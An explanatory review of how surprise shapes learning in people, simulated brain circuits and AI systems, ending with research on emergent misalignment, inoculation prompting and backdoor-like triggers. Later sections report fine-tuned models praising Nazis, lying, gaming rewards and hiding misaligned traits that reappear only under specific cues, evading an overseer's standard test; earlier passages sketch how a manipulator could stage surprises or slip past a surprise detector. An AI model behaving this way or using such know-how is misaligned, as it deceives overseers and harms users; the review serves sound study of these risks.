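Li and colleagues told their participants whether surprises would last, but people usually have to work this out for themselves. In *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, Koch, Zika and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when surprises recur but the odds never change. Their 102 participants, half aged 19 to 30 and half aged 50 to 73, repeatedly chose between two symbols from a set of three to win points.

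The low and high symbols each gave rewards close to their own average. The middle symbol usually gave a high reward, but 20% of the time it gave about 35 points less. It still averaged about 17 points more per choice than the low symbol, so a player choosing between those two should always have picked it.

After one of these bad payouts, players choosing between the middle and low symbols picked the middle one 70% of the time, down from 82%. The drop was 17.6 percentage points among the older players and 6.6 points among the younger ones, but the younger players' drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Milder disappointments from the same symbol had no such effect.

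The bad payouts also distorted what players believed. Their estimates of each symbol's value were about right on average in the second half of the game, but they underestimated the 17-point difference between the middle and low symbols. Older players underestimated it by 3.7 points, and younger players by 1.9.

A model in which surprise immediately raises the learning rate fitted the players' choices best overall, but it was the best model for only 30 of the 102 players. A model that learns at different rates from good and bad news fitted almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart here because most of the big surprises in the game were bad. Neither model reliably reproduced the difference between older and younger players.

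This result is more relevant to manipulation than the sound experiment because the surprises changed people's choices and made them lose points. A manipulator might not need to fake a lasting change if one well-timed bad result can put someone off the better option. But even right after a bad payout, people still chose the better symbol about 70% of the time.

Nobody in these games was trying to deceive the players. A manipulator could choose surprises for their effect, but people who know that someone else controls what they see may become suspicious and discount it, as they might discount advice from someone who has something to gain.

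### How brain circuits could do this

Most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that affects how neurons respond to their inputs, comes from the locus coeruleus. This cluster of fewer than 100,000 neurons in the brainstem has fibres that reach much of the brain, and it fires in response to surprising events of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, noradrenaline strengthens incoming signals and weakens the local activity that sustains an existing pattern, which could help the brain switch from one context to another.

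The evidence that this happens in people is indirect. Recordings from a monkey show pupil size rising and falling with the activity of the locus coeruleus. But other brain chemicals, including acetylcholine and serotonin, also affect pupil size and may affect learning rates.

Two computer models show how a network of neurons could detect surprise and use it to control its own plasticity. The first, in Iigaya's *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* (2016), starts with connections between neurons (synapses) that are either weak or strong. Rewards make them switch with a fixed probability. When that probability was 0.002, the simulated network estimated the odds of reward reliably but could not keep up when they reversed. At 0.2, it adjusted quickly but its estimates were noisy.

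Iigaya therefore used metaplastic synapses, which can change how readily they switch. The longer the odds stay the same, the more of these synapses settle into states that are hard to alter. This makes the network's estimates steadier, but the longer the odds have been stable, the longer the network takes to adapt when they change.

A separate surprise detector solves this. It keeps running averages of rewards over short and long periods and learns how far apart they usually are. When the gap becomes much larger than usual, the detector sends a signal that makes the synapses easier to change. The signal stops once the detector's estimate of the usual gap has risen to match. With the detector, the time needed to adapt no longer depended on how long the stable period had lasted.

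Iigaya did not simulate a manipulator, but the design suggests that one could make the synapses easier to change by delivering a sudden run of rewards. If the manipulator shifted rewards slowly enough, the two averages would stay close together and the detector would not respond. Repeated swings in reward would raise the detector's baseline for the gap between the averages, so a later real change would have to be bigger to set it off.

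The second model, SpikeSuM, has simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. In *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise*, Barry and Gerstner (2024) gave it a sequence of pictures to predict. A typical version had 16 pictures, each of which could be followed by any of four others. At each step, the rule for which pictures could follow which had a 0.1% chance of changing.

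SpikeSuM measures surprise with two groups of neurons. The predicted picture excites one group and the observed picture inhibits it, while the other group does the opposite. If the prediction is right, excitation and inhibition cancel out and both groups stay fairly quiet. If it is wrong, the groups become active, which triggers a chemical signal that makes the connections between neurons change faster.

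Barry and Gerstner compared SpikeSuM, which uses surprise-driven learning, with an otherwise identical network whose constant learning rate they had set to the best value they could find. Over 10,000 steps, SpikeSuM learned each new rule faster and settled at a lower error. It did almost as well as two statistical algorithms designed to detect change points. However, every rule change was genuine, so we can't tell from this result how the two networks would compare if someone staged the changes.

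The researchers also had 85 people watch picture sequences and report how surprised they felt. Their reports correlated with SpikeSuM's surprise signal at 0.76 when the rule changed partway through and at 0.84 when it did not. The signal therefore partly tracks how surprised people feel, but the researchers did not test whether the viewers' brains learn the way the model does.

The basic version of SpikeSuM overwrites the old rule each time it learns a new one. Barry and Gerstner therefore built a larger version with several copies of the network, called modules, in which only the module that currently predicts best can learn. A small error refines the rule stored in that module, while a large one usually switches learning to another module, so the first module's memory stays intact. When an old rule returned, the network switched back to the module that had stored it instead of relearning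 it.

This is close to the context switch that Li and colleagues propose. A misleading surprise would make a learner with a single module lose what it knew, but a learner with several could store the staged pattern separately and return to its old knowledge once the staging stopped. The false pattern would stay in memory, though, and similar events could bring it back. The design also needs at least as many modules as there are rules to learn, so a manipulator who kept inventing new patterns might eventually use up the spare modules.

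## Which AI systems learn more from what surprises them?

Standard training changes nearly every neural network somewhat more after a surprising example. A few research systems also use surprise to determine what to store or how firmly. Some networks develop a similar response during training and then learn faster in changeable conditions, even with their weights frozen. But as of December 2026, no known public document describes a deployed AI agent that uses a surprise signal to control its learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from small networks, offline fine-tuning and language models run on test sequences.

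### Ordinary training

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the Shannon surprise of the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, its surprise is −ln p nats.

The size of each adjustment depends on the gradient, which is how fast the surprise changes as a weight or a score changes. For the correct token's logit, the gradient works out at p − 1, so its size is 1 − p:

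| Probability p | Surprise in nats | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

As a token's probability p falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its surprise grows 66-fold, but the gradient on its logit grows only tenfold. Below about p = 0.01 the gradient hardly grows, so a nearly impossible token produces about the same gradient as a merely unlikely one.

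Because 1 − p is a prediction error, ordinary training resembles the error-correcting update with a learning rate that surprise does not affect. The gradients on the model's other weights also depend on the rest of the network, so 1 − p is only a rough guide to how much the whole model changes. It also doesn't measure how much learning a surprising fact changes the model's other answers.

Developers usually train language models with an optimiser such as Adam, which partly cancels the effect of surprise. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and divides it by their typical recent size. If all the gradients became ten times larger, Adam's steps would soon return to their old size.

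Adam offsets an isolated surprise much less than a sustained one. With its usual settings, and if earlier gradients pointed in no consistent direction, a single gradient ten times the usual size produces an immediate step about 9.5 times the usual size, and one a hundred times the usual size produces a step about 30 times as large. A long run of erratic errors therefore makes Adam take smaller steps for a gradient of a given size, whereas it would make a learner that infers volatility learn faster.

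### A memory that changes while the model runs

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) introduces a family of language models whose long-term memory learns more from surprising text. The memory is made of fast weights, a small neural network that keeps learning as the model reads. The idea comes from human memory, since people remember events better when they violate expectations.

The memory learns from each token in five steps:

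1. The model converts the token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The key is what the memory will look up, and the value is what it should return.
2. The memory produces its present answer for that key. The loss is the squared distance between this answer and the value.
3. The model calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this the momentary surprise.
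4. It combines the gradient with the past surprise, carried over from earlier tokens: new S = η × old S − θ × gradient.
5. It fades the old memory slightly and adds the result: new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + new S.

The carry-over η works like momentum, θ sets how much the latest surprise counts, and α is a forgetting gate. All three vary from token to token, and the model learns during its original training how to set them. It can drop earlier surprise when the context changes by setting η near 0, or clear the memory by setting α near 1.

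A memory with only one number shows what momentum does. Suppose it holds the support agent's estimate that 30% of urgent requests are honest, with θ at 0.05, η at 0.9 and no forgetting. An honest ticket has a gradient of 2 × (0.30 − 1), or −1.4, and moves the estimate to 0.37, just as the simple rule with a learning rate of 0.10 did. Momentum then keeps raising the estimate, to 0.43 and then 0.49, even if the next two inputs have nothing to do with urgent requests. With no further evidence, it would approach 1.

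Momentum also helps the memory capture relevant information that follows a surprising input, even if that information is not surprising itself, according to *Titans + MIRAS*, Google's own account of the work (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025). In the one-number memory, a second honest ticket would raise the estimate from 0.37 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 without momentum.

This works only when the later information agrees with the earlier information. If the second ticket is fraudulent, the estimate still rises, from 0.37 to 0.40, because the update carried over from the first ticket is larger than the correction from the second. A real Titans model could prevent this by lowering η at the right moment, if it had learned to do so in training.

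The gradient of a squared error has no upper limit, unlike the gradient on a logit, so an error twice as large produces an update to the memory twice as large. In Google's example, a picture of a banana peel appears in the middle of a serious financial report. The high surprise marks the picture as important or anomalous, and the memory prioritizes storing it. But a stray picture is an oddball, and an ideal learner would learn almost nothing from it about the rest of the report.

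MIRAS, a broader framework for designing such memories, includes a variant called YAAD that is less sensitive to outliers such as a single typo. YAAD replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows linearly once the error passes a threshold, so larger errors beyond that point do not produce larger updates. This cap would also slow the memory's response to the first sign of a real change.

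A Titans memory learns at a higher rate when surprised only if its trained gates raise the rate. Its gradient is proportional to a prediction error, so with constant settings it would correct the same fraction of every error. Behrouz and colleagues say that many earlier fast-weight models also rely on momentary surprise. One is DeltaNet, which corrects a stored value by a fraction of its error and has no momentum.

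Titans also has a persistent memory, a set of learned numbers that the model places in front of every input. These numbers hold general knowledge of the task and stay fixed during use, so they can't drift. But the model's output also depends on the memory that changes.

The largest Titans model tested had 760 million parameters, which is small for a language model. At 340 million parameters, the versions that combined the memory with attention averaged between 46.6% and 47.5% on language and common-sense tests. A standard transformer averaged 42.9%, and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting gate to DeltaNet, averaged 45.4%. These figures compare whole designs, so they don't show how much of the gain came from surprise. The experiments tested prediction and recall, not whether surprising input could change a model's preferences.

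### Surprise that selects what a model keeps

In SpikeSuM, the network of simulated neurons, surprise affects how much the learner changes. Surprise can also determine which experiences a learner stores and trains on again. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) used surprise this way to reduce forgetting in a language model fine-tuned on one task after another.

SuRe scores each training text by its average Shannon surprise per token. It saves the most surprising texts from each task and mixes them into the training for later tasks. The store holds 2% of the data, divided equally among the tasks seen so far.

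Hazard and colleagues combined this with two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Training changes the fast adapter directly, and after every step the slow adapter moves a small part of the way towards it. If the slow adapter moves 0.5% of the way each time, it roughly averages the fast adapter's weights over the last 200 steps, so brief changes have little effect on it. The finished model uses only the slow adapter.

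The researchers tested the method on T5, an older language model from Google. The table gives its average accuracy across all tasks after it had trained on the last one:

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| Random replay | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Surprise replay | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Random replay with slow adapter | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| Surprise replay with slow adapter | 78.1% | 75.1% |
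| All tasks trained together | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Replay accounts for most of the improvement. Choosing surprising texts instead of random ones adds 3 points on the longer sequence, but the comparison favours SuRe because only SuRe was given information about where each task began and ended.

Hazard and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on the 15 tasks, in which both methods had this information and saved texts after finishing each task. Surprise replay beat random replay by 1.5 points with a store of 1,500 texts and by 0.7 with 300. With 150, random replay led by 0.2 points. They also report that surprise selection did poorly in two earlier comparisons by other groups, one on language models and one on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

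The choice of surprise measure made a bigger difference. When SuRe measured surprise only on the label the model had to predict, rather than on the whole text, accuracy on the 15 tasks fell from 72.1% to 61.2%. Hazard and colleagues think a few surprising labels filled the store and crowded out the others.

In these experiments, surprise helped keep the model stable, because the model rehearsed surprising old texts so that it would not forget them. If an agent trained on its own tickets, the same rule would save the most surprising ones and train on them repeatedly. One unusual ticket could then have a large, lasting effect on the agent, even at a constant learning rate.

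Some designs use surprise to adjust both the learning rate for an experience and how readily the agent discards it. Khanda, Baqar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments* by giving every stored experience a stability score between 0 and 1. The score rises faster for experiences that had large prediction errors, were novel or led to other informative experiences, and it falls when similar experiences brought conflicting rewards.

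A combined usefulness rating, also between 0 and 1, sets how fast an experience's stability score rises. With the default settings, an experience rated 0.5 approaches its final score almost five times as fast as one rated 0.1. The final scores are close, at about 0.98 and 0.91, so surprise mainly affects how soon an experience becomes stable. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the method reduced forgetting by 67% to 80%. These agents learned continually, but from simulated rewards.

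### Frozen networks that learned how fast to learn

Surprise can affect learning even if nobody builds in a rule for it and the weights never change. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) showed this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* with a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so it can track recent events without changing its weights.

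Wang and colleagues trained the network to choose between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities. At each step, it received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. The probabilities stayed steady in some training episodes and changed often in others. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on the task that Behrens and colleagues had used with people, which alternates between stable and volatile periods.

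The network used a higher learning rate in the volatile periods, as people do. The pattern appeared across eight training runs from different random starting points. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility, although no one had designed them to.

The network adapted within a few trials, with learning rates thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 the researchers used to train its weights. That training had in effect taught it a second, faster way of learning, suited to the kinds of change it had met. So an agent's learning rate can still vary after its weights are frozen. What the network learns this way lasts only as long as its internal activity, unless something else stores it.

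### Do language models do this in context?

A language model can also learn from the text in its context window while its weights stay fixed. Its training data contain many kinds of change, so it might have picked up a similar tendency to learn more from surprises. Tests so far have given mixed results, mostly from small or older models.

The most suggestive result comes from Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2, a model with about a billion parameters, 1,000 numbers scattered around 300 and then switched to numbers scattered around 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but the predictions also spread out, as if the model had become less certain, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

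A learner that assumed no change was possible would have averaged all the numbers, and after 100 new ones it would still have predicted about 336. The model adapted too quickly to be that kind of learner, but a steady learner with a short memory would also have adapted quickly.

Sarfati and colleagues then alternated between the two ranges in ten stretches of 1,000 numbers each. The model adapted faster at the later switches, which they call early evidence that it had begun to learn the pattern of switching. It may have raised its learning rate because the range kept changing. But each later switch returned to a range already in its context, so it may have just recognised an old pattern. Switching to a new range each time would separate the two explanations.

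Other results look more like steady learning. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested versions of three small models on sequences of 100 observations with a sudden change halfway through, such as a loaded die starting to favour a different face. A filter that discounts old evidence by a constant factor at each step described the models' predictions well. If such a filter keeps 90% of the weight of old evidence at each step, its learning rate settles at 0.10. However, the researchers did not compare this filter with one whose discount changes after a surprise, so their result doesn't rule out a surprise-driven learner.

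Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, directly studied responses to rare events. They had 110 people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose repeatedly between two options. In one task, the risky option usually gained one point but lost 10 points a tenth of the time.

People became more likely to switch after the rare loss, whichever option they had just chosen. Of those who had chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the risky one after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it gain a point. The models showed no such general effect of surprise. The latest result strongly affected their next choice but had almost no effect one round later. On average, between 78% and 91% of the models' choices were for the option that had just scored higher, compared with 67% of people's.

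Many other tests measure learning in ways that can't answer this question. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports typical learning rates of 0.09 to 0.22 in symmetric choice tasks and 0.17 to 0.33 when one option paid better. But each figure summarises a whole run, so it can't show whether the rate rose after a surprise.

*CogJev* (2026) tested whether models changed their choices when the better of two options became the worse one. The model Intern chose the new best option 42% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal and 91% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Another model, Minitaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials. A model that learns more from surprises must be able to adapt to a reversal, but a model that learns at a constant rate can adapt too.

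A better test would show a model equally surprising observations after a stable history and after a volatile one, and measure its learning rate for each observation, as Foucault and Meyniel did with people. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, also recommends comparing different ways of storing past events and showing when outdated context misleads a model.

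### What is deployed in late 2026

Developers usually train a language model once and then deploy it with fixed parameters, according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025). *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes deployed models as adapting through material in their context, such as user preferences and feedback. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can also keep text about a user between conversations. A surprising conversation can therefore affect what these systems do later without changing their parameters.

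Some released models contain fast weights. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has error-correcting layers related to DeltaNet. The fast weights in these layers change more when the stored value is further from the new one, but the model clears them at the end of each sequence, so nothing they learn carries over to the next. These layers are the closest documented case to surprise-driven plasticity in a model that people can use today.

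Wu's own prototype shows what a more lasting version might look like. It writes to a removable patch on a table of stored word patterns, and the patch persists between requests. Each write moves an entry partway towards a new target. Deleting the patch restores the original model.

A small version of the prototype kept all 16 test facts after a second round of writing, compared with 2 to 4 when Wu used ordinary gradient updates. But the model could recall them only if the question used the wording from its training. A larger version made 35,000 writes in a row without breaking down, but afterward it answered 12 fewer of 448 test questions correctly than before.

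Some commercial products outside language models adapt their weights after installation. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec Software, which makes image-recognition software for factories, that adapts to changing production conditions. The trade publication classifies the feature under continual learning and model retraining, but that isn't evidence that it learns more from what surprises it.

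Companies don't publish everything about how their products learn, so some products may use an undocumented surprise signal. An agent with a text memory might learn more from surprises without one. If the support agent tends to write notes about strange tickets and skip routine ones, surprise already determines what it keeps. A note based on one strange ticket could then influence hundreds of later decisions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* warns that such summaries can still sound authoritative after changing conditions have made them wrong.

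## Does surprising training data change a model's values or only its facts?

Surprising training data can change both a model's facts and its values. When a language model trains on an unexpected fact, that fact tends to appear in unrelated answers. Training on a narrow set of harmful or merely odd answers can also change how a model behaves in situations they don't cover. Surprise predicts the spread of facts quite well, but most of the evidence that it drives the spread of values is indirect. The experiments below used language models trained offline, not agents that learn while deployed.

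### How a surprising fact spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how a single new text affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words.

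One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers call this priming. They measured it by giving the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and comparing the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average of (probability after / probability before)

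If the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 after every opening, the score would be 100.

Sun and colleagues trained models from three families (PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama) on each text separately. They included the text in an ordinary training run as one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive steps. Before training, they measured eight properties of each text, including its length, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the text. The lower this probability was, the more priming occurred. Texts caused priming when the probability was below about 0.001, a Shannon surprise of about 10 bits, and caused very little when it was higher.

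The same pattern appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword, where the openings and starting probabilities are identical. This check is needed because the score divides by the keyword's starting probability, so rare words might get high scores just because they are rare.

The link between surprise and priming was already clear after PaLM-2 had been shown a text three times, even when the showings were 20 steps apart. Priming was much weaker across themes, so a text about a colour had little effect on answers about countries or jobs. The link was also much weaker when the text was only in the model's context window, so an agent that only reads a strange ticket is less exposed to this effect than one that trains on it.

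Nobody knows exactly why surprising facts spread further. One possible explanation is that a model has to change more to memorise a surprising text, and the extra change affects its other outputs. Priming grew in step with memorisation over the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The gradient on the keyword's own score can't explain the pattern by itself, because it hardly varies at such low probabilities.

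### Two ways to contain the spread

Sun and colleagues then changed how surprising the keyword was while keeping the claim the same. They had Gemini rewrite the texts so that related words led up to the keyword, a method they call "stepping stones". One original text says that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first mentions a bright red-orange colour, which makes "vermilion" much easier for the model to predict.

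They tested the rewrites on 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The rewrites cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the claims. Picking the worst texts may exaggerate the benefit, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But simple rewording and spelling out a claim's consequences both reduced priming less than these rewrites did. This is good evidence that surprise is a cause of the spread.

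The other remedy changes the weights. After 20 training steps, the researchers undid the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM-2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

The researchers found this method by chance and can't explain it. When they did the opposite and kept only the largest 15% of changes, the model retained both the fact and its spread. Large and small changes each seem able to store the fact, but the spread seems to depend mostly on the large ones.

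A model that thinks sand is vermilion has a false belief, but its preferences may be unchanged. Whether surprising data can also change preferences is a separate question.

### When a narrow habit changes broad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes as narrow bad behaviour generalising to worse behaviour elsewhere.

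Harmless training data can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These models became misaligned, but models trained on popular tastes did not.

Surprise could explain the difference, because a model presumably expects an unpopular taste less than a popular one. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that the model takes the unpopular answers as a sign of malign intent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two sets of answers differ both in how surprising they are and in what they imply about the speaker.

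In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Another model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and Tan and colleagues counted answers scoring below 50 as misaligned. Because the test scores only answers to questions, it doesn't measure how a model acts.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues wanted a model to learn one thing from training data without learning another. In their method, inoculation prompting, the training examples include an added instruction to show the unwanted trait. They remove the instruction after training.

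In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned models on answers to school mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. They then asked the models about other subjects in English. The table shows how the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered when told only to be helpful and concise:

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in lower-case Spanish |
|---|---|---|
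| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral instruction learned both habits together, so it rarely showed just one. Telling the model to speak Spanish during training stopped it from speaking Spanish afterwards, but it still learned to use capitals. The result depends somewhat on the test instruction, since the 75% figure fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

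The researchers then used the same method against emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it separately on insecure code, on examples of gaming a stated success measure, and on the unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misalignment once the sentence was removed. The models still wrote insecure code, so the method had limited only the broader change in behavior.

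*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt lowered the share of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a 75–90% reduction in misalignment in production reinforcement learning, where a model had learned to game its rewards.

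Tan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of surprise. A Spanish answer to an English question is very surprising, and training can reduce that surprise by making the model speak Spanish everywhere. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is much less surprising, so it changes the model less. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.001 to 0.9, the gradient on that word's score falls from 0.999 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters any less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

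### Is surprise the reason?

Tan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B ten questions with one-word answers at intervals during training. One question asked for the common word for H2O. In the run with the Spanish instruction, the probability of "WATER" rose almost to 1, while that of "Agua" soon levelled off. This confirms that the model learned to write in capitals but not to answer in Spanish. But the researchers didn't measure how surprising the training answers were, so the result doesn't show why.

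A better test changed what the model expected while leaving the wording of the instruction alone. The researchers first taught the model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, with one of several instructions:

- With "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German even as Bob.
- With "You are Alice", it went on speaking Spanish as Bob.
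- With "You are Alice" but without the earlier lesson about Alice, it spoke German as Bob.

The name Alice protected the model only if it already led the model to expect German, as the surprise explanation predicts. The result was less consistent in another version, where Alice used capitals and Bob spoke Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

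Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) compared many instructions in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same idea. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted trait before training and, after training, how well it had worked as an inoculation. The correlations between the two measures were 0.57 for cheating on coding tests, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

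In one exception, three instructions that made a model very agreeable did little to stop it from learning to agree. In another, none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they all reduced the cheating it learned. The second exception need not contradict the surprise explanation. An instruction could raise the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, making the answer much less surprising but still too rare to show up in most small samples. Counting how often a trait appears is therefore a crude measure of surprise.

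Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple formula:

change in ordinary use = k × (trait level in the training examples − trait level the instruction produces before training)

Here k is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose the training examples rate 90 out of 100 for playfulness, and before this training the model rates 10 by default and 80 when told to be playful. If k is 1, ordinary training raises the model's playfulness by 80 points, and inoculated training, which includes the instruction to be playful, raises it by 10. In 32 comparisons on GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 and slightly lower for the largest changes.

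This formula has the same form as the support agent's update rule, with k in place of the learning rate. Because k doesn't rise with the gap, the formula describes something closer to a steady learner than a surprise-driven one. However, the gap is a difference in ratings, not a direct measure of surprise.

*Inoculation Adapters* tests the explanation without using an instruction. Riché and colleagues first trained an adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model, froze it, and trained a second adapter on examples that showed both a wanted trait and the unwanted one. Then they discarded the first adapter.

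They did this in nine setups with models from five families. In most of them, the first adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second round of training, so the examples were less surprising. On average, the finished models showed less of the unwanted trait than models trained with inoculation prompts, but the confidence intervals were wide. A random adapter of the same size had no effect.

One experiment shows the difference between the adapter and the instruction especially clearly. The researchers trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed. The untrained model couldn't write the cipher when told to, so the instruction could hardly have made the coded text less surprising. With the adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training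 data contained no ordinary French words.

Riché and colleagues suggest another explanation for this success. Whatever the second adapter does learn about the unwanted trait may depend on the first adapter, and so stop working when they remove that adapter. Lower surprise would produce the same result. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait also reduced both traits somewhat, which surprise alone doesn't easily explain.

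### A trait hidden behind a trigger

The main rival explanation is that the model learns the unwanted trait, but only for prompts like those it saw in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that this explains part of the benefit in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example starts with the same sentence, a model may treat that sentence as a condition for everything it learned. Removing the sentence then hides the good traits along with the bad ones.

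To test this, Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier setups and added irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the planet Venus. An irrelevant sentence shouldn't make bad behaviour less surprising, but some suppressed the traits in some setups. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back much of the unwanted one. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance.

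Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden traits directly. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When they later asked the model its name in the format of those 90 answers, it said Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this. But when they put the instruction back, the model said Hitler nearly every time, and it often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

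Diluting bad data can hide a trait in the same way. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to format its answers as a Python string. An overseer who used only the standard test would conclude that the model's values had not changed.

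Later work found similar triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training, and a cue from that stage raised misalignment from 21% to 51%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back a suppressed trait more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in internal state predicted this better than the prompt's wording did, but the result is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

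Triggers can't be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that instructions asking for the unwanted trait worked better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection also remained when the instruction was present during the test, which is when a hidden trait should appear. Both processes probably contribute, and the balance seems to vary between setups.

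In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the method, a member of one of the research teams proposes a third explanation, in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen its bad persona. Less surprise would only weaken the push towards the trait, but an instruction that made the model behave worse than the examples would reverse it. Wichers and colleagues' formula allows for such a reversal, and they report one case of it.

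Even a real reduction in a bad trait doesn't guarantee that the model gains the corresponding good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompting rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, which takes more than no longer agreeing with it.

### The closest link between surprise and values

Dubiński and colleagues also compared more and less surprising training data. They collected confidently wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions from GPT-4.1 and from Qwen3-32B, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with the same inoculation prompt. A model's own answers are usually less surprising to it than another model's. When the test included the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's.

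The researchers extended this to five sets of answers for two other models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. Misalignment under the trigger rose with the training data's Shannon surprise (its negative log-likelihood). This comes closer than the other experiments to showing that more surprising data changes a model's values more. But answers from different sources also differ in style and content. And Qwen3-32B was not substantially less misaligned after training on its own answers than after training on another model's.

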